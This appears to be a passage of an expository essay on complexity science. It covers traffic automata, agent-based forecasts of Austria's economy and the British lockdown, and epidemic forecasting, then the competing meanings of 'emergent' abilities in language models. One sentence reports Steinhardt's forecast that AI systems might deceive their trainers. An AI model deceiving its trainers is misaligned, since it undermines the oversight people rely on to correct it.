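The speed of sound depends on the squares, which are equal on both grids. How a flow carries momentum also depends on the fourth powers, which are equal only on the triangular grid. No regular three-dimensional grid has this property, so researchers had to project a four-dimensional grid into three dimensions.

According to *Construction of Molecular Dynamics Like Cellular Automata Models*, Wolfram was among those who rigorously derived the equations for the triangular gas. The result confirms that very different small-scale rules can produce the same large-scale law. But physicists had known that law since the nineteenth century and designed the gas to reproduce it, so the gas predicted nothing new about water. Its main legacy is a practical tool, the lattice Boltzmann method, which Succi, Karlin and Chen trace to these automata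 in *Role of the H Theorem in Lattice Boltzmann Hydrodynamic Simulations*. The method tracks average numbers of particles instead of individual ones, and has worked well for flows ranging from slow seepage through irregular channels to turbulence.

### Traffic jams without accidents

Kai Nagel and Michael Schreckenberg published their traffic automaton in 1992. A road is a row of cells, usually 7.5 metres long, and each cell is empty or holds one car. As *The Nagel-Schreckenberg model revisited* sets out, all cars follow four rules at every step:

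1. Increase speed by 1, up to the maximum.
2. If the speed is now greater than the number of empty cells ahead, reduce it to that number.
3. With probability p, reduce speed by 1 for no reason, but never below 0.
4. Move forward by that many cells.

If a step lasts one second, a maximum speed of 5 means 135 km/h. Suppose a line of cars travels at speed 5 with five empty cells between them, and one driver randomly slows to 4. The gap behind that car shrinks to four cells, so the next driver must brake to 4 and may randomly drop to 3. The driver behind must then brake to 3 and may drop to 2. On a busy road the disturbance can grow until a car stops, without any accident or obstacle. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards along the road.

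The traffic model becomes elementary Rule 184 when the maximum speed is 1 and cars never slow at random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in pairs and obtained a three-state description that distinguishes empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

The four rules are a minimal explanation of traffic jams that have no visible cause. If any one of them is left out, the model no longer reproduces basic features of real traffic. *Single-vehicle data of highway traffic* uses a refined version of the model, with continuous positions, to simulate the relation between traffic density and flow on a motorway. The paper notes that the original model also produces this relation, though more coarsely.

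The model is fast enough for real-time use, since large simulations of this kind can handle a million or more vehicles. But Nagel, in *Individual Adaption in a Path-Based Simulation of the Freeway Network of Northrhine-Westfalia*, found that letting simulated drivers turn at random failed even in simple cases, such as a junction where most traffic runs north–south. He gave each driver a choice of ten routes and let the drivers adapt, then varied the set-up to check that the results were robust. These checks did not measure the simulation's accuracy on real roads. To show skill as an operational forecast, the model would have to beat baselines such as assuming that speeds in half an hour will match current speeds, or the usual speeds for that hour and weekday. The model is much better supported as an explanation of traffic than as a way to forecast it.

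### "A New Kind of Science"

In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram proposed that scientists look for simple programs behind natural phenomena instead of relying mainly on equations. He also argued that almost every process that isn't obviously simple is as computationally powerful as any other. If so, irreducibility would be common, and forecasters could often do no better than simulate. *Prediction* (2010) interprets this as basically giving up hope of predictive mathematical laws, and presents Israeli and Goldenfeld's work as a way to reconcile the two views.

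Reviewers objected that Wolfram's book offered few tests. The physicist Steven Weinberg wrote in 2002 that Wolfram's computer experiments had not convincingly explained any real-world complex phenomenon. A resemblance between an automaton's output and a seashell is weak evidence that the automaton explains the shell, since some automata can produce any pattern from a suitable starting state. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that Wolfram's proposed deterministic model of fundamental physics could not match experiments on entangled particles while also respecting relativity.

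Wolfram has continued to extend the programme. In October 2026, *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* applied it to biology, under the name "ruliobiology", to explain how natural selection and computational irreducibility together shape living things. Ruliobiology will answer the reviewers' objection only if it makes successful novel predictions about the forms of living things.

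## Have agent-based models forecast economies and epidemics?

Nagel and Schreckenberg's traffic automaton, which gives rules to individual drivers, is a simple agent-based model. Economists have built much larger ones, including a model of Austria with an agent for every resident, and several teams have scored these models' forecasts against simple baselines. Epidemic forecasts have undergone similar tests, but most came from models that track populations instead of individuals.

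### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the best-known agent-based model in 1969 and developed it in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Two groups of households live on a grid with some empty squares. In one common version, a household moves to an empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours belong to its own group.

One move can set off others. A household with eight neighbours, three of them (38%) from its own group, is content with that share. If one of the three leaves, the share falls to two in seven (29%), and the household leaves too. Such chains continue until nearly everyone is content. In a random starting pattern, about half of a typical household's neighbours belong to its own group. By the end about 70% do, more than twice the share any household required.

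Schelling showed that a city could become segregated even if its residents' preferences were much milder than a desire for segregation, so segregation alone doesn't show that residents want it. But he did not show that mild preferences segregated any particular city. In the United States, discriminatory lending and contracts that barred black buyers could produce a similar pattern.

Schelling's segregation model doesn't forecast which neighbourhoods will change, or when. To do that, a modeller would need data on real households, including where they live, their preferences and local house prices. The forecast would then have to be more accurate than assuming that each neighbourhood's make-up will be the same next year. Schelling wasn't trying to forecast, so the lack of a forecast isn't a flaw in his model, but the model's fame isn't evidence that agent-based models can forecast.

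### An economy with 8.8 million agents

Most agent-based models of whole economies have been built to reproduce general patterns, such as irregular booms and busts or the unequal sizes of firms. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) instead tried to forecast a particular economy, Austria's, from a particular date. Their model had one agent for each of the country's 8.8 million residents and each of its firms.

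Most of the model's parameters came directly from official statistics. The census gave the number of people in and out of work, and government accounts gave an average income tax rate of 21%. Input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, gave the materials each industry needs. These data also set the model's starting point, so the simulated economy begins with the same total output and industry sizes as the real one.

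Each simulated quarter then runs in the same order:

1. Firms and households forecast growth and inflation with a simple rule, re-estimated every quarter, that predicts the next value from the latest one.
2. Each firm plans to produce last quarter's demand plus the expected growth.
3. Firms borrow and hire, then produce as much of the plan as their workers, materials and machines allow.
4. Customers visit firms at random, with better odds for large firms and low prices, and buy what they can.
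5. Everyone's accounts are updated, and firms that owe more than they own go bankrupt.

Suppose a firm had orders for 1,000 chairs last quarter and expects 1% growth. It plans to make 1,010 but has enough workers for only 990. If customers then want 950, it keeps 40 in stock and plans about 960 for the next quarter. It now needs fewer workers, and those who lose their jobs buy less from other firms. Because chance affects who meets whom in the model, Poledna and colleagues averaged 500 runs for each forecast.

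### Austria against simple baselines

Poledna and colleagues started the model from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019 and forecast up to three years ahead. They compared its forecasts with those of four other models. The first, an autoregressive model, predicts each quarter's growth from the growth of the quarter before. The second, a vector autoregression, does this for several linked series at once, and the third, an error-correction model, adds long-run relations between them. The fourth is of a type that central banks commonly use, in which households and firms plan optimally for the future.

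The table shows the typical error in the level of GDP, in per cent. The last three rows are calculated from the percentage differences that Poledna and colleagues report.

| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| Error-correction | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |
| Central-bank type | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
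| Agent-based | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |

Three years ahead, the agent-based model's error was 49% lower than the vector autoregression's but 3% higher than the plain autoregressive model's. Neither difference was statistically significant. The error-correction model, which has no agents, had the smallest GDP error at every horizon shown. An earlier working paper, also called *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model*, said that the model could "significantly outperform" standard ones in the long run. The published version says only that it can compete with them, and the figures support this weaker claim.

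The model had mixed results when forecasting individual industries. Its errors for construction were 8% to 24% lower than the baseline's, but its three-year error for real estate was nearly four times the baseline's. Poledna and colleagues suggest that the model does worse where policy or accounting conventions drive the figures. They also note that they used revised data. Austria's input–output tables usually appear four or five years late, so nobody could have made exactly these forecasts at the time.

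The agent-based model may have tied with the autoregressive model because its simulated firms and households themselves forecast with an autoregressive rule, and their expectations largely determine how fast the simulated economy grows. Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, found further evidence that the agents add little. They rebuilt the model for Austria, adapted it to Italy, and varied the number of agents. The smallest versions had one agent for every 100,000 real people or firms. The largest had one for every real person or firm in Austria and one for every ten in Italy.

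The number of agents made no difference to accuracy. In both countries the forecasts were about as good as those of basic econometric models, and generally somewhat better two to three years ahead. Di Domenico and colleagues concluded that the model works mainly as a conventional macroeconomic model and that the detailed data add little. Its agents are too alike, and their behaviour is too well coordinated, for their interactions to matter much.

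Central banks have taken an interest anyway. The Bank of Canada uses a variant in its analysis of monetary policy, and the Bank of Italy hosts a fast open-source version. *BeforeIT.jl* (Meligrana, Devetak and colleagues, 2025) describes the open-source version.

### Thirty-eight countries

The best results so far come from Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*. They added a housing market, more varied households and more detailed bank lending, and used one agent for every thousand real ones. They also let firms set production targets that only partly account for limits on workers, materials and machines.

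They tuned seven parameters on data from 1990 to early 2013, then made forecasts for all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017. The table gives the range of results for one of their two tuning methods, over horizons from one quarter to three years. A positive figure means a smaller error than the autoregressive baseline.

| Quantity | Poledna's model | New model |
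|---|---|---|
| GDP | −3% to −12% | +38% to +63% |
| Inflation | −2% to +4% | +44% to +63% |
| Household consumption | −12% to −22% | +35% to +60% |
| Investment | +28% to +31% | +51% to +62% |

If these gains hold up, they are large enough to matter to a finance ministry. Wiese and colleagues also ran a comparison that penalizes extra parameters. Their model beat Poledna's in about 65% of cases, a much narrower win, though they think the set-up put their model at a disadvantage.

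The researchers chose the seven parameters that appeared to improve forecasts the most. If they judged this on the years they later used for scoring, the test was not fully out-of-sample. Three of the parameters were switches that let a firm respond to its own sales and costs when it forecasts demand and sets prices. Tuning turned all three off in all 38 countries, so each firm relied on forecasts for its industry or the whole economy. The improvement must have come from other changes, and it isn't clear how much of it depends on agents interacting. The next step should be to publish forecasts in advance and score them.

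### A forecast from one table

Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, instead used a simpler model. His simulation uses one year's input–output table, the size of the workforce and the normal rate of unemployment. About 2,000 simulated workers start firms where they see unmet demand, and firms close when they run out of money. Once the simulated economy roughly reproduces the table, it runs freely for 12 months, and its growth is the forecast for the following year.

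Jaraiz emphasizes five "normal" years in Austria, when his average error was 0.42 percentage points. A constant forecast of 2% growth would have missed by 0.54 points, and he takes the difference as a sign that the table has predictive content. Seven professional forecasters also missed by 0.54 points on average, but in that comparison he accepts that five years are too few to establish a difference. Over all nine years from 2011 to 2019, his error for Austria was 1.22 points, compared with 0.79 for the International Monetary Fund. Poledna's model had an error of 0.51 points, but only in a version that used the actual exports, imports and government spending of the years it was forecasting.

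The constant forecast of 2% can also be scored over all nine years, using the growth figures that Jaraiz lists. (For Austria, these come from a slightly different series than the one he used to score the model.)

| Country | Jaraiz's error (points) | Error of constant 2% growth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.22 | 0.84 |
| Sweden | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Germany | 3.68 | 0.95 |

The constant forecast is more accurate than Jaraiz's model in all three countries. In Sweden, it is also more accurate over the seven years that Jaraiz calls normal, with an error of 0.73 points against the model's 0.80. His model predicted too much growth for Germany in every year, which he attributes to its assumption that foreign demand is fixed.

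Jaraiz argues that the crisis years are not a fair test because the model predicts what an economy would do without outside shocks. But forecasters don't know in advance which years will be normal. For Germany, he links almost every year to some special event, from the eurozone crisis to new emissions tests for cars, which leaves few years that could count against the model. *Input Output Tables as Sufficient Statistics* (2026) likewise claims accurate short-run forecasts only for normal years.

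Jaraiz also used the same code to make 2011 forecasts for other countries. Five of the 15 forecasts he lists were within half a point, but the one for the Czech Republic was more than eight points too high.

### The British lockdown

Extrapolating a trend is hard to beat as a forecasting method while the trend continues. A model of how industries depend on one another should be more useful when a shock hits some industries much harder than others, as the COVID-19 lockdowns did. On 21 May 2020, a team that included the complexity scientist Doyne Farmer forecast that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than in the last quarter of 2019. The first official estimate was a fall of 22.1%. The median forecast of outside institutions that May was a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England's was 30%.

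*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) describes the model and examines why the forecast did so well. The model is a network of 55 industries that buy from one another, updated day by day with simple rules. Each industry orders supplies, draws on its stocks, and produces as much as demand, workers and materials allow. If it can't fill every order, it divides its output among customers in proportion to their orders. The model isn't strictly agent-based, because one representative firm stands for each industry and one household for all consumers.

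The model's main innovation was in how it represented the spread of shortages. In the simplest input–output models, an industry needs all its inputs in fixed proportions, so closing restaurants would stop steel production because steelmakers buy restaurant meals. Models that let firms substitute inputs freely make the opposite mistake and allow steelmakers to replace iron with meals. Pichler and colleagues asked industry analysts to rate which inputs each industry could not go two months without, and only shortages of those inputs limited production in their model.

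The model took the lockdown's direct effects as inputs. Pichler and colleagues had to assume how many workers each industry would lose and how far consumers would cut back. Their estimates of consumer behaviour came from a 2006 American study of a hypothetical flu pandemic. They published eight weeks into the lockdown, when part of the fall in output had already happened.

The post-mortem combined six sets of assumptions about lost workers with five about shortages, giving 30 scenarios. Predicted falls in output ranged from a little over 10% to about 50%. The assumed loss of workers usually mattered more than the treatment of shortages. The original forecast used one of the more severe assumptions, which had not been designed for Britain. It worked well partly because many firms, including nearly all car plants, closed without being ordered to.

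The forecast's precision was also partly luck. When Pichler and colleagues reran the closest equivalent of their original set-up with better data on inventories, the error for total output rose from 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. The original forecast was wrong by an average of 13.5 points for individual industries, but many of these errors cancelled out in the total. Even in the scenario chosen afterwards as the best, the simulated car industry ran at 63% of its normal level, while the real one ran at little more than 20%. Air transport ran at about 50% in the model and 3% in reality.

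But the network did contribute. If the model had assumed the same loss of workers but let industries substitute inputs freely, it would have predicted a fall about as mild as the median outside forecast. The model also reproduced a less obvious difference between two sectors that both lost few workers directly. Public administration hardly shrank, while a group of scientific and technical services fell to about 75% of its earlier output because other industries stopped ordering from it. The model also reproduced the recovery of cement and plaster makers when building work resumed.

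This is the best economic forecast in complexity science's record, and the only one described here that was published before the outcome was known. Complexity science deserves only part of the credit, since input–output analysis dates from the 1930s and the model builds on earlier work about natural disasters. One success also can't show how well the method would do in the next crisis, when forecasters will again have to guess the initial shock.

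### Flu on the flight network

Networks have also helped with epidemics. Alessandro Vespignani, who had worked on the epidemic threshold in scale-free networks, helped build a model that divides the world into 3,362 populations around airports in 220 countries. Flights and commuting carry infected people between them. Within each population the model uses standard epidemic equations with an element of chance, so it too does not simulate every person.

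In 2009 the team estimated how easily the new H1N1 influenza spread, largely from when travellers from Mexico took it to other countries. They predicted that the northern hemisphere's main wave would peak in the autumn, well before the usual winter flu season. *Real-time numerical forecast of global epidemic spreading* (Tizzoni et al., 2012) compared the forecasts with surveillance data from 48 countries and found good agreement on the timing of the peaks.

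The forecasts of how many people would fall ill were less reliable because they depended on existing immunity and vaccination, which nobody could measure well at the time. The timing forecast was a success because it came before the wave and differed from the ordinary seasonal pattern. But a forecast based on past pandemics would have been harder to beat than the seasonal pattern, since the pandemics of 1918 and 1957 had also peaked in the autumn in the United States.

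Brockmann and Helbing (2013), in *The Hidden Geometry of Complex, Network-Driven Contagion Phenomena*, found a much simpler way to describe such spread. They replaced distance in kilometres with an "effective distance" based on air traffic. If a fraction P of the passengers leaving one place travel to another, the effective length of that link is

d = 1 − ln P

and the effective distance between two cities is the shortest total along any route. Suppose 1% of the passengers leaving city A fly straight to city C. That link has a length of 5.6. If half of A's passengers fly to a hub, and a fifth of the hub's passengers fly on to C, the two links add up to only 4.3. The disease will therefore probably reach C through the hub.

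On a map drawn this way, an epidemic spreads outwards from its origin at a nearly constant speed, so a city at twice the effective distance should have its first case after about twice as long. Although the speed depends on the disease, the order in which the epidemic reaches cities is determined almost entirely by the flights. Effective distance replaces thousands of routes with a single variable, which is a good example of emergence in the coarse-graining sense.

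Brockmann and Helbing showed that effective distance accounted for arrival times far better than geographical distance in the 2009 influenza and 2003 SARS outbreaks. Their analysis came years after both outbreaks, and geographical distance is a weak baseline when people travel by air. Still, the idea is easy to test on a new epidemic, because forecasters can publish the expected order of arrival as soon as they know where the outbreak began.

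### COVID-19 forecasts and last week's numbers

The largest test of epidemic forecasts began in April 2020, when the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub started collecting weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups. Each group gave a range of possible outcomes. The scoring rewarded narrow ranges and penalized those that missed the actual outcome. The baseline forecast used the latest week's number for the coming weeks, with a range based on the size of past changes.

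In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 27 models that had regularly forecast deaths. About two-thirds beat the baseline, and a combination of all the eligible forecasts was the most consistently accurate. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead. Mechanistic models, which simulate how infection passes through a population, had no clear advantage as a group over purely statistical models, although one mechanistic model, from the University of Massachusetts, was among the most accurate.

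Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow infections by several weeks. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined case forecasts from 24 teams. Most teams beat the baseline overall, but they did worst when cases were changing quickly. As the Delta and Omicron waves rose, which was when hospitals most needed a warning, ranges meant to contain the true number 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

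Few of these results come from complexity science, since most of the mechanistic models were based on the epidemic equations of the 1920s. The Hub's scores show how hard forecasting is for all modelers, and they set a demanding standard for agent-based models.

### Can these models fit anything?

Economists have long objected that agent-based models have too many free parameters. Once modellers drop the assumption that people behave optimally, they can choose among countless rules of thumb, and some combination will match almost any data. Poledna and colleagues accept that reproducing familiar patterns, such as booms and busts, is therefore a weak test of a model.

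They answer the objection by taking most parameters from official statistics and scoring forecasts on later data. This largely works, since their model forecasts about as well as the standard ones. But its extra detail brings no clear improvement over a two-parameter equation.

Modellers scored on later data can still choose rules, years and baselines after seeing the results. In Pichler and colleagues' 30 scenarios, for example, reasonable-looking assumptions gave anything from a bad recession to the loss of half the economy. They declined to search for the best-fitting version because, with only one lockdown to match, they would have overfitted. Their forecast deserves credit because they had committed to one scenario in May.

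Some modellers reply that prediction was not their goal. Joshua Epstein, in *Why Model?* (2008), listed 16 other reasons to build a model, such as explaining a mechanism or deciding what data to collect. He noted that plate tectonics explains earthquakes without predicting when they will strike. Nicholas Thompson and Patrick Derr answered in 2009 that an explanation is only as strong as the predictions it makes. Klaus Troitzsch then pointed out that the two sides meant different things by "prediction". Plate tectonics does predict where most earthquakes will occur, but not when any one of them will.

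The debate has continued, partly because there are few successes to cite. In 2018, organizers had to cancel a contest to predict the Swedish general election with agent-based models. The following year, Bruce Edmonds and colleagues publicly asked for documented examples of models that had predicted useful aspects of social systems.

Epstein's position is reasonable for a model like Schelling's. It is harder to defend when a central bank or health ministry uses a model to choose a policy, because advice about what a lockdown or a rise in interest rates will do is a prediction. Accurate forecasts of GDP in quiet years do little to support such advice. To support it, modellers would need to publish their own estimate of a policy's effect and a standard model's estimate before the policy begins, then compare both with what happens.

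## What do people claim when they call an AI ability emergent?

People who call an AI ability emergent may be making any of at least five claims, and one of these can be true of an ability even if the others are false.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The developers did not train the model for the ability directly | Examples of the task, or close variants, in the training data |
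| The ability appeared suddenly as models grew | Medium-sized models with medium scores |
| Nobody could have predicted it | An advance forecast, based only on smaller models, that turned out right |
| It surprised the model's makers | Records showing that they expected it |
| The network formed a new internal description of its task | Experiments that alter the supposed description and leave the ability unchanged |

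Suddenness and unpredictability are easy to confuse. Water freezes suddenly, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when. A slow change can also surprise people who weren't measuring it.

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found that AI researchers used "emergent" in at least four ways. Some used it for an ability that the developers had not trained for, and others for nearly the opposite, an ability that the model had learned from its training text.

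"Not trained for" can mean that the training data contained nothing relevant. Rogers and Luccioni knew of no ability that met this standard, because companies keep their data secret and researchers had no good method for tracing an output back to the text behind it. The phrase can also mean only that the developers didn't know what the data contained, in which case "emergent" describes their ignorance. For example, ChatGPT could produce plausible but often illegal chess moves, which is unsurprising given how many chess games are on the web.

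*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a study that compared models' answers with how often related phrases occurred together in the training text. As models grew, their answers followed these frequencies more closely on trivia questions but less closely on translation and school mathematics. Memorized text therefore explains some abilities much better than others, although this doesn't prove that the training text lacked relevant examples of mathematics.

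Surprise is the easiest of the five claims to establish, but it tells us the least about the model. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes a report of a talk by Dario Amodei, a former research head at OpenAI. Amodei said the company discovered while training GPT-3 that the model could speak Italian and write Python, but learned only from a user's tweet that it could build websites in JavaScript. Perhaps a smaller model could have done some of this too, if anyone had asked it to.

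### Steinhardt's argument

The idea that abilities emerge in neural networks is older than language models. Berti and colleagues trace it to the physicist John Hopfield, who asked in 1982 whether memory could arise from many simple neurons acting together, as magnetism arises from many atoms. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that everything a neural network learns is emergent in this older sense, because programmers specify only the network's basic structure and how it learns. The newer sense, which concerns scale, spread through a few papers and blog posts in 2021 and 2022.

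The most influential of the blog posts was *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022), part of the series "More Is Different for AI" by Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley. It borrowed Anderson's slogan and defined emergence as a qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase in scale. Steinhardt used "phase transition" only for sharp changes, so emergence also included gradual ones. For example, uranium starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed densely together, while workers specialize gradually as a population grows.

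Steinhardt then argued that machine learning had already gone through several such changes. Cheaper storage had made it practical for computers to learn from data. A gigabyte cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. IBM published its first statistical translation model in 1988, although the idea dated from 1949. Better hardware later let deep neural networks overtake simpler methods. GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do new tasks from instructions or a few examples in the prompt, although nobody had explicitly trained them to do this. In an effect called grokking, small networks got all their training examples right within 1,000 steps but began to solve new examples only after about 100,000.

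Steinhardt dated these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that they were becoming more common. If so, a forecaster who extends current trends should expect those trends to break more and more often. Steinhardt therefore concluded that pure extrapolation is self-defeating.

He advised forecasters to expect new kinds of behaviour, including failures that no current system shows, and to start work on those failures early. He wanted them to rely more on philosophical reasoning, though he thought empirical findings often generalize surprisingly far. A week later, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, he proposed thought experiments as a further guide, and he later used them to forecast that AI systems might deceive their trainers.

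One reader of *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* objected that all the evidence for past shifts was empirical, and that Steinhardt had given no example of philosophy predicting a shift better. Steinhardt replied that he hadn't meant philosophy was superior. He guessed that most machine-learning researchers would rely 95% on data and 5% on philosophy. He recommended a more even split and put his own at 70 to 30.

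The argument justifies wide error bars but barely supports any particular split between data and philosophy. Four changes picked in hindsight can't establish that breaks are becoming more frequent, especially when they range from the price of storage to the training of a single small network. Steinhardt conceded that his list probably suffered from selection bias, and offered to bet that more phase transitions would follow. To settle such a bet, both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a phase transition.

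### Smooth loss and abrupt abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (February 2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a reason why extrapolation might fail without warning. They noted that a language model's loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any one skill affects only a small part of it. Suppose one in every 100,000 words a model has to predict is the answer to a sum, and its loss on those words falls from 5 to zero. Its average loss falls by only 0.00005, too little to notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days.

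Their best-known example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

Ganguli and colleagues also wrote that developers may not know what a finished model can do until somebody gives it the right input. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that they could get it to discuss any topic. In the team's own experiment, larger models worked increasingly well as simple recommendation systems, with hardly any explicit training. More testing can uncover a finished model's hidden abilities, but developers can't use it alone to predict what a model ten times larger will do.

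Later that year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at Google, published the most widely used definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Drawing on Steinhardt and Anderson, they called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models, and supported this with graphs of test scores that stayed near chance and then jumped.

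That conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. An ability that small models lack may still depend on something that improves steadily in them, just as water gets measurably colder before it freezes. Wei and colleagues themselves found that a model's loss on a task can improve while its score stays near chance, though they said this didn't let them predict when the score would rise.

The definition doesn't require suddenness either. CSET observes that professional basketball players have abilities they lacked at age five, which meets the formal definition even though they improved gradually. Wei and colleagues separately called some abilities unpredictable in the sense that training did not explicitly include the tasks. They also accepted that better training data could produce the same ability in a smaller model, so the size at which an ability appears depends partly on how developers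 trained that family of models.

Journalists used the word even more loosely. The American television programme *60 Minutes* said that some AI systems were "teaching themselves" unexpected skills. CSET notes that self-teaching was never part of any scientific definition of emergence.

### The Santa Fe critique

Krakauer and colleagues of the Santa Fe Institute, a complexity research centre, think most claims of emergent abilities in AI have little to do with emergence. They would reserve the word for abilities that involve emergence in the coarse-graining sense, where new large-scale variables inside the network explain or predict its behaviour. They list five conditions and say the term typically applies when at least some of them hold.

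| Condition | Meaning | Possible case in a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More parts of the same kind produce a new organization with a simpler description | A language model whose loss dropped suddenly as it acquired an internal structure for grammar |
| Criticality | A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces an organization that suits a new description | A convolutional network (a type often used for images) whose learned features changed form just as its test error peaked |
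| Compression | The system builds a compressed internal representation and makes use of it | Othello-GPT, a network that learned a board game from lists of moves |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of elements that it can combine to represent its data | Units that represent abstractions in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models |
| Generalization | What the system learned from one task helps it solve different ones | Language models that predicted how physical systems would behave over time, without extra training |

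Krakauer and colleagues accept the convolutional network as a case of emergent capability, but find the evidence for language models incomplete. Othello-GPT illustrates their doubts. Researchers trained it only on legal Othello moves and found a representation of the board inside it. Another study then described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it much less compact than it first seemed. Krakauer and colleagues also think there is only weak evidence that the network used the representation to predict moves.

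On this view, a jump in a test score is neither necessary for emergence, as fluids show, nor sufficient for it. If a programmer writes a program one line at a time and tests it after each line, it may fail every test until she adds the last line, and then pass them all. The score has jumped, but the program has not reorganized itself and nobody has gained a simpler way to describe it.

Krakauer and colleagues also object to the comparison with phase transitions in physics. The temperature of a magnet is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model refers to billions of interdependent parameters, an enormous body of text, or both.

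Their other main argument is about where a system's complexity comes from. A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed because of how large numbers of silicon and oxygen atoms interact, though nobody designed the atoms to do this. Krakauer and colleagues call this "knowledge-out" emergence, because complex behaviour comes out of simple and nearly identical parts. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system absorbs structure from a complex environment, as brains, organisms and economies do.

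Language models belong to the knowledge-in group, since training adjusts each parameter separately to fit a huge amount of human writing. An ability may therefore need no explanation beyond having been learned. In the extreme case, a model could match every regularity in its training text one by one and have no simpler internal description. Its behaviour alone wouldn't reveal this, so researchers have to look inside the network. Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. For example, birds have evolved to keep their distance from each other, match their neighbours' direction and stay together, and the flock steers around obstacles as a unit.

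Krakauer and colleagues criticized an early version of Berti and colleagues' survey for overlooking all this. Berti and colleagues have since adopted Krakauer's standard, and now ask whether a compact mechanism tracks an ability, whether altering the mechanism alters the ability, and whether someone who knows the mechanism's state can ignore the underlying parameters. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list have never been tested this way.

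The Santa Fe standard is more useful for explaining abilities than for forecasting them. Krakauer and colleagues admit that they have no theory of which tasks need a reorganized network and which need only a bigger one. A government that wants to know whether the next model will suddenly be able to break into computer systems needs an answer even if the ability doesn't meet the five conditions.

### Capability and intelligence

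Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They define intelligence as using a few compact ideas to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy, as physicists use the inverse-square law for gravity, light and sound. They call such intelligence an "unproven feature" of language models, which they compare to collections of calculators.

They wrote that abilities once called emergent had turned out to be fragile or narrow, and cited two studies from 2024, one on mathematical reasoning and one on analogies in GPT models. Those studies are now weak evidence about what language models can do, because later models are much better at reasoning. Berti and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on a test of PhD-level science, above human experts. Today's models are stronger than o3.

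Researchers have also found a mechanism of roughly the kind that Krakauer and colleagues asked for. According to Berti and colleagues, it appears in three families of language models and works in three stages. Early layers turn words into abstract variables, middle layers continue the pattern in those variables, and later layers turn the result back into words. The researchers could identify the variables with more than 98% accuracy, even for words they had not used to build the decoder. The older GPT-2 models lacked a robust version of the first stage and did badly on the pattern task.

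Krakauer and colleagues' argument from efficiency doesn't depend on old test scores. They define intelligence as solving problems quickly, with few ideas and very little energy. A model could solve every problem anyone gave it and still fail this definition if it used too much electricity, so the disagreement is partly about what to call intelligence. They also quote Anthropic researchers who found that only an overwhelmingly large causal graph could faithfully describe a model's mechanisms. This is evidence against a compact description of the whole model, but a single ability may still have a simple mechanism.

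### Does "it emerges" explain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, attacked the word in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), long before anyone applied it to language models. He noted that if emergence means large-scale behaviour that arises from the interaction of smaller parts, then everything bigger than a quark is emergent. He argued that someone who learns that intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions about how any mind will behave, because the statement fits every possible outcome. He suggested deleting "emergent" from a sentence to see whether the meaning changes. He had no objection to "emerges from" if a specific model follows, as when a physicist says that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms and gives the equations.

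*Is Emergence Magic?*, a 2025 reply, objects that Yudkowsky criticized weak versions of emergence instead of those of its leading proponents. It recalls an exchange in which a commenter offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence, and Yudkowsky answered that their absence was just as emergent. He had a point, since a few large-scale variables describe iron well whether or not it is magnetic.

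But a claim of emergence in the coarse-graining sense can be tested. If pressure, density and flow speed are enough to predict how water will move, then two bodies of water that match in all three, under the same outside conditions, must move alike, however their molecules differ. One well-checked exception would refute the claim. Some systems may have no such description, and the cellular automaton Rule 30 is a plausible example. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2026) likewise treats emergence as measurable, with temperature, magnetism and herd immunity as examples.

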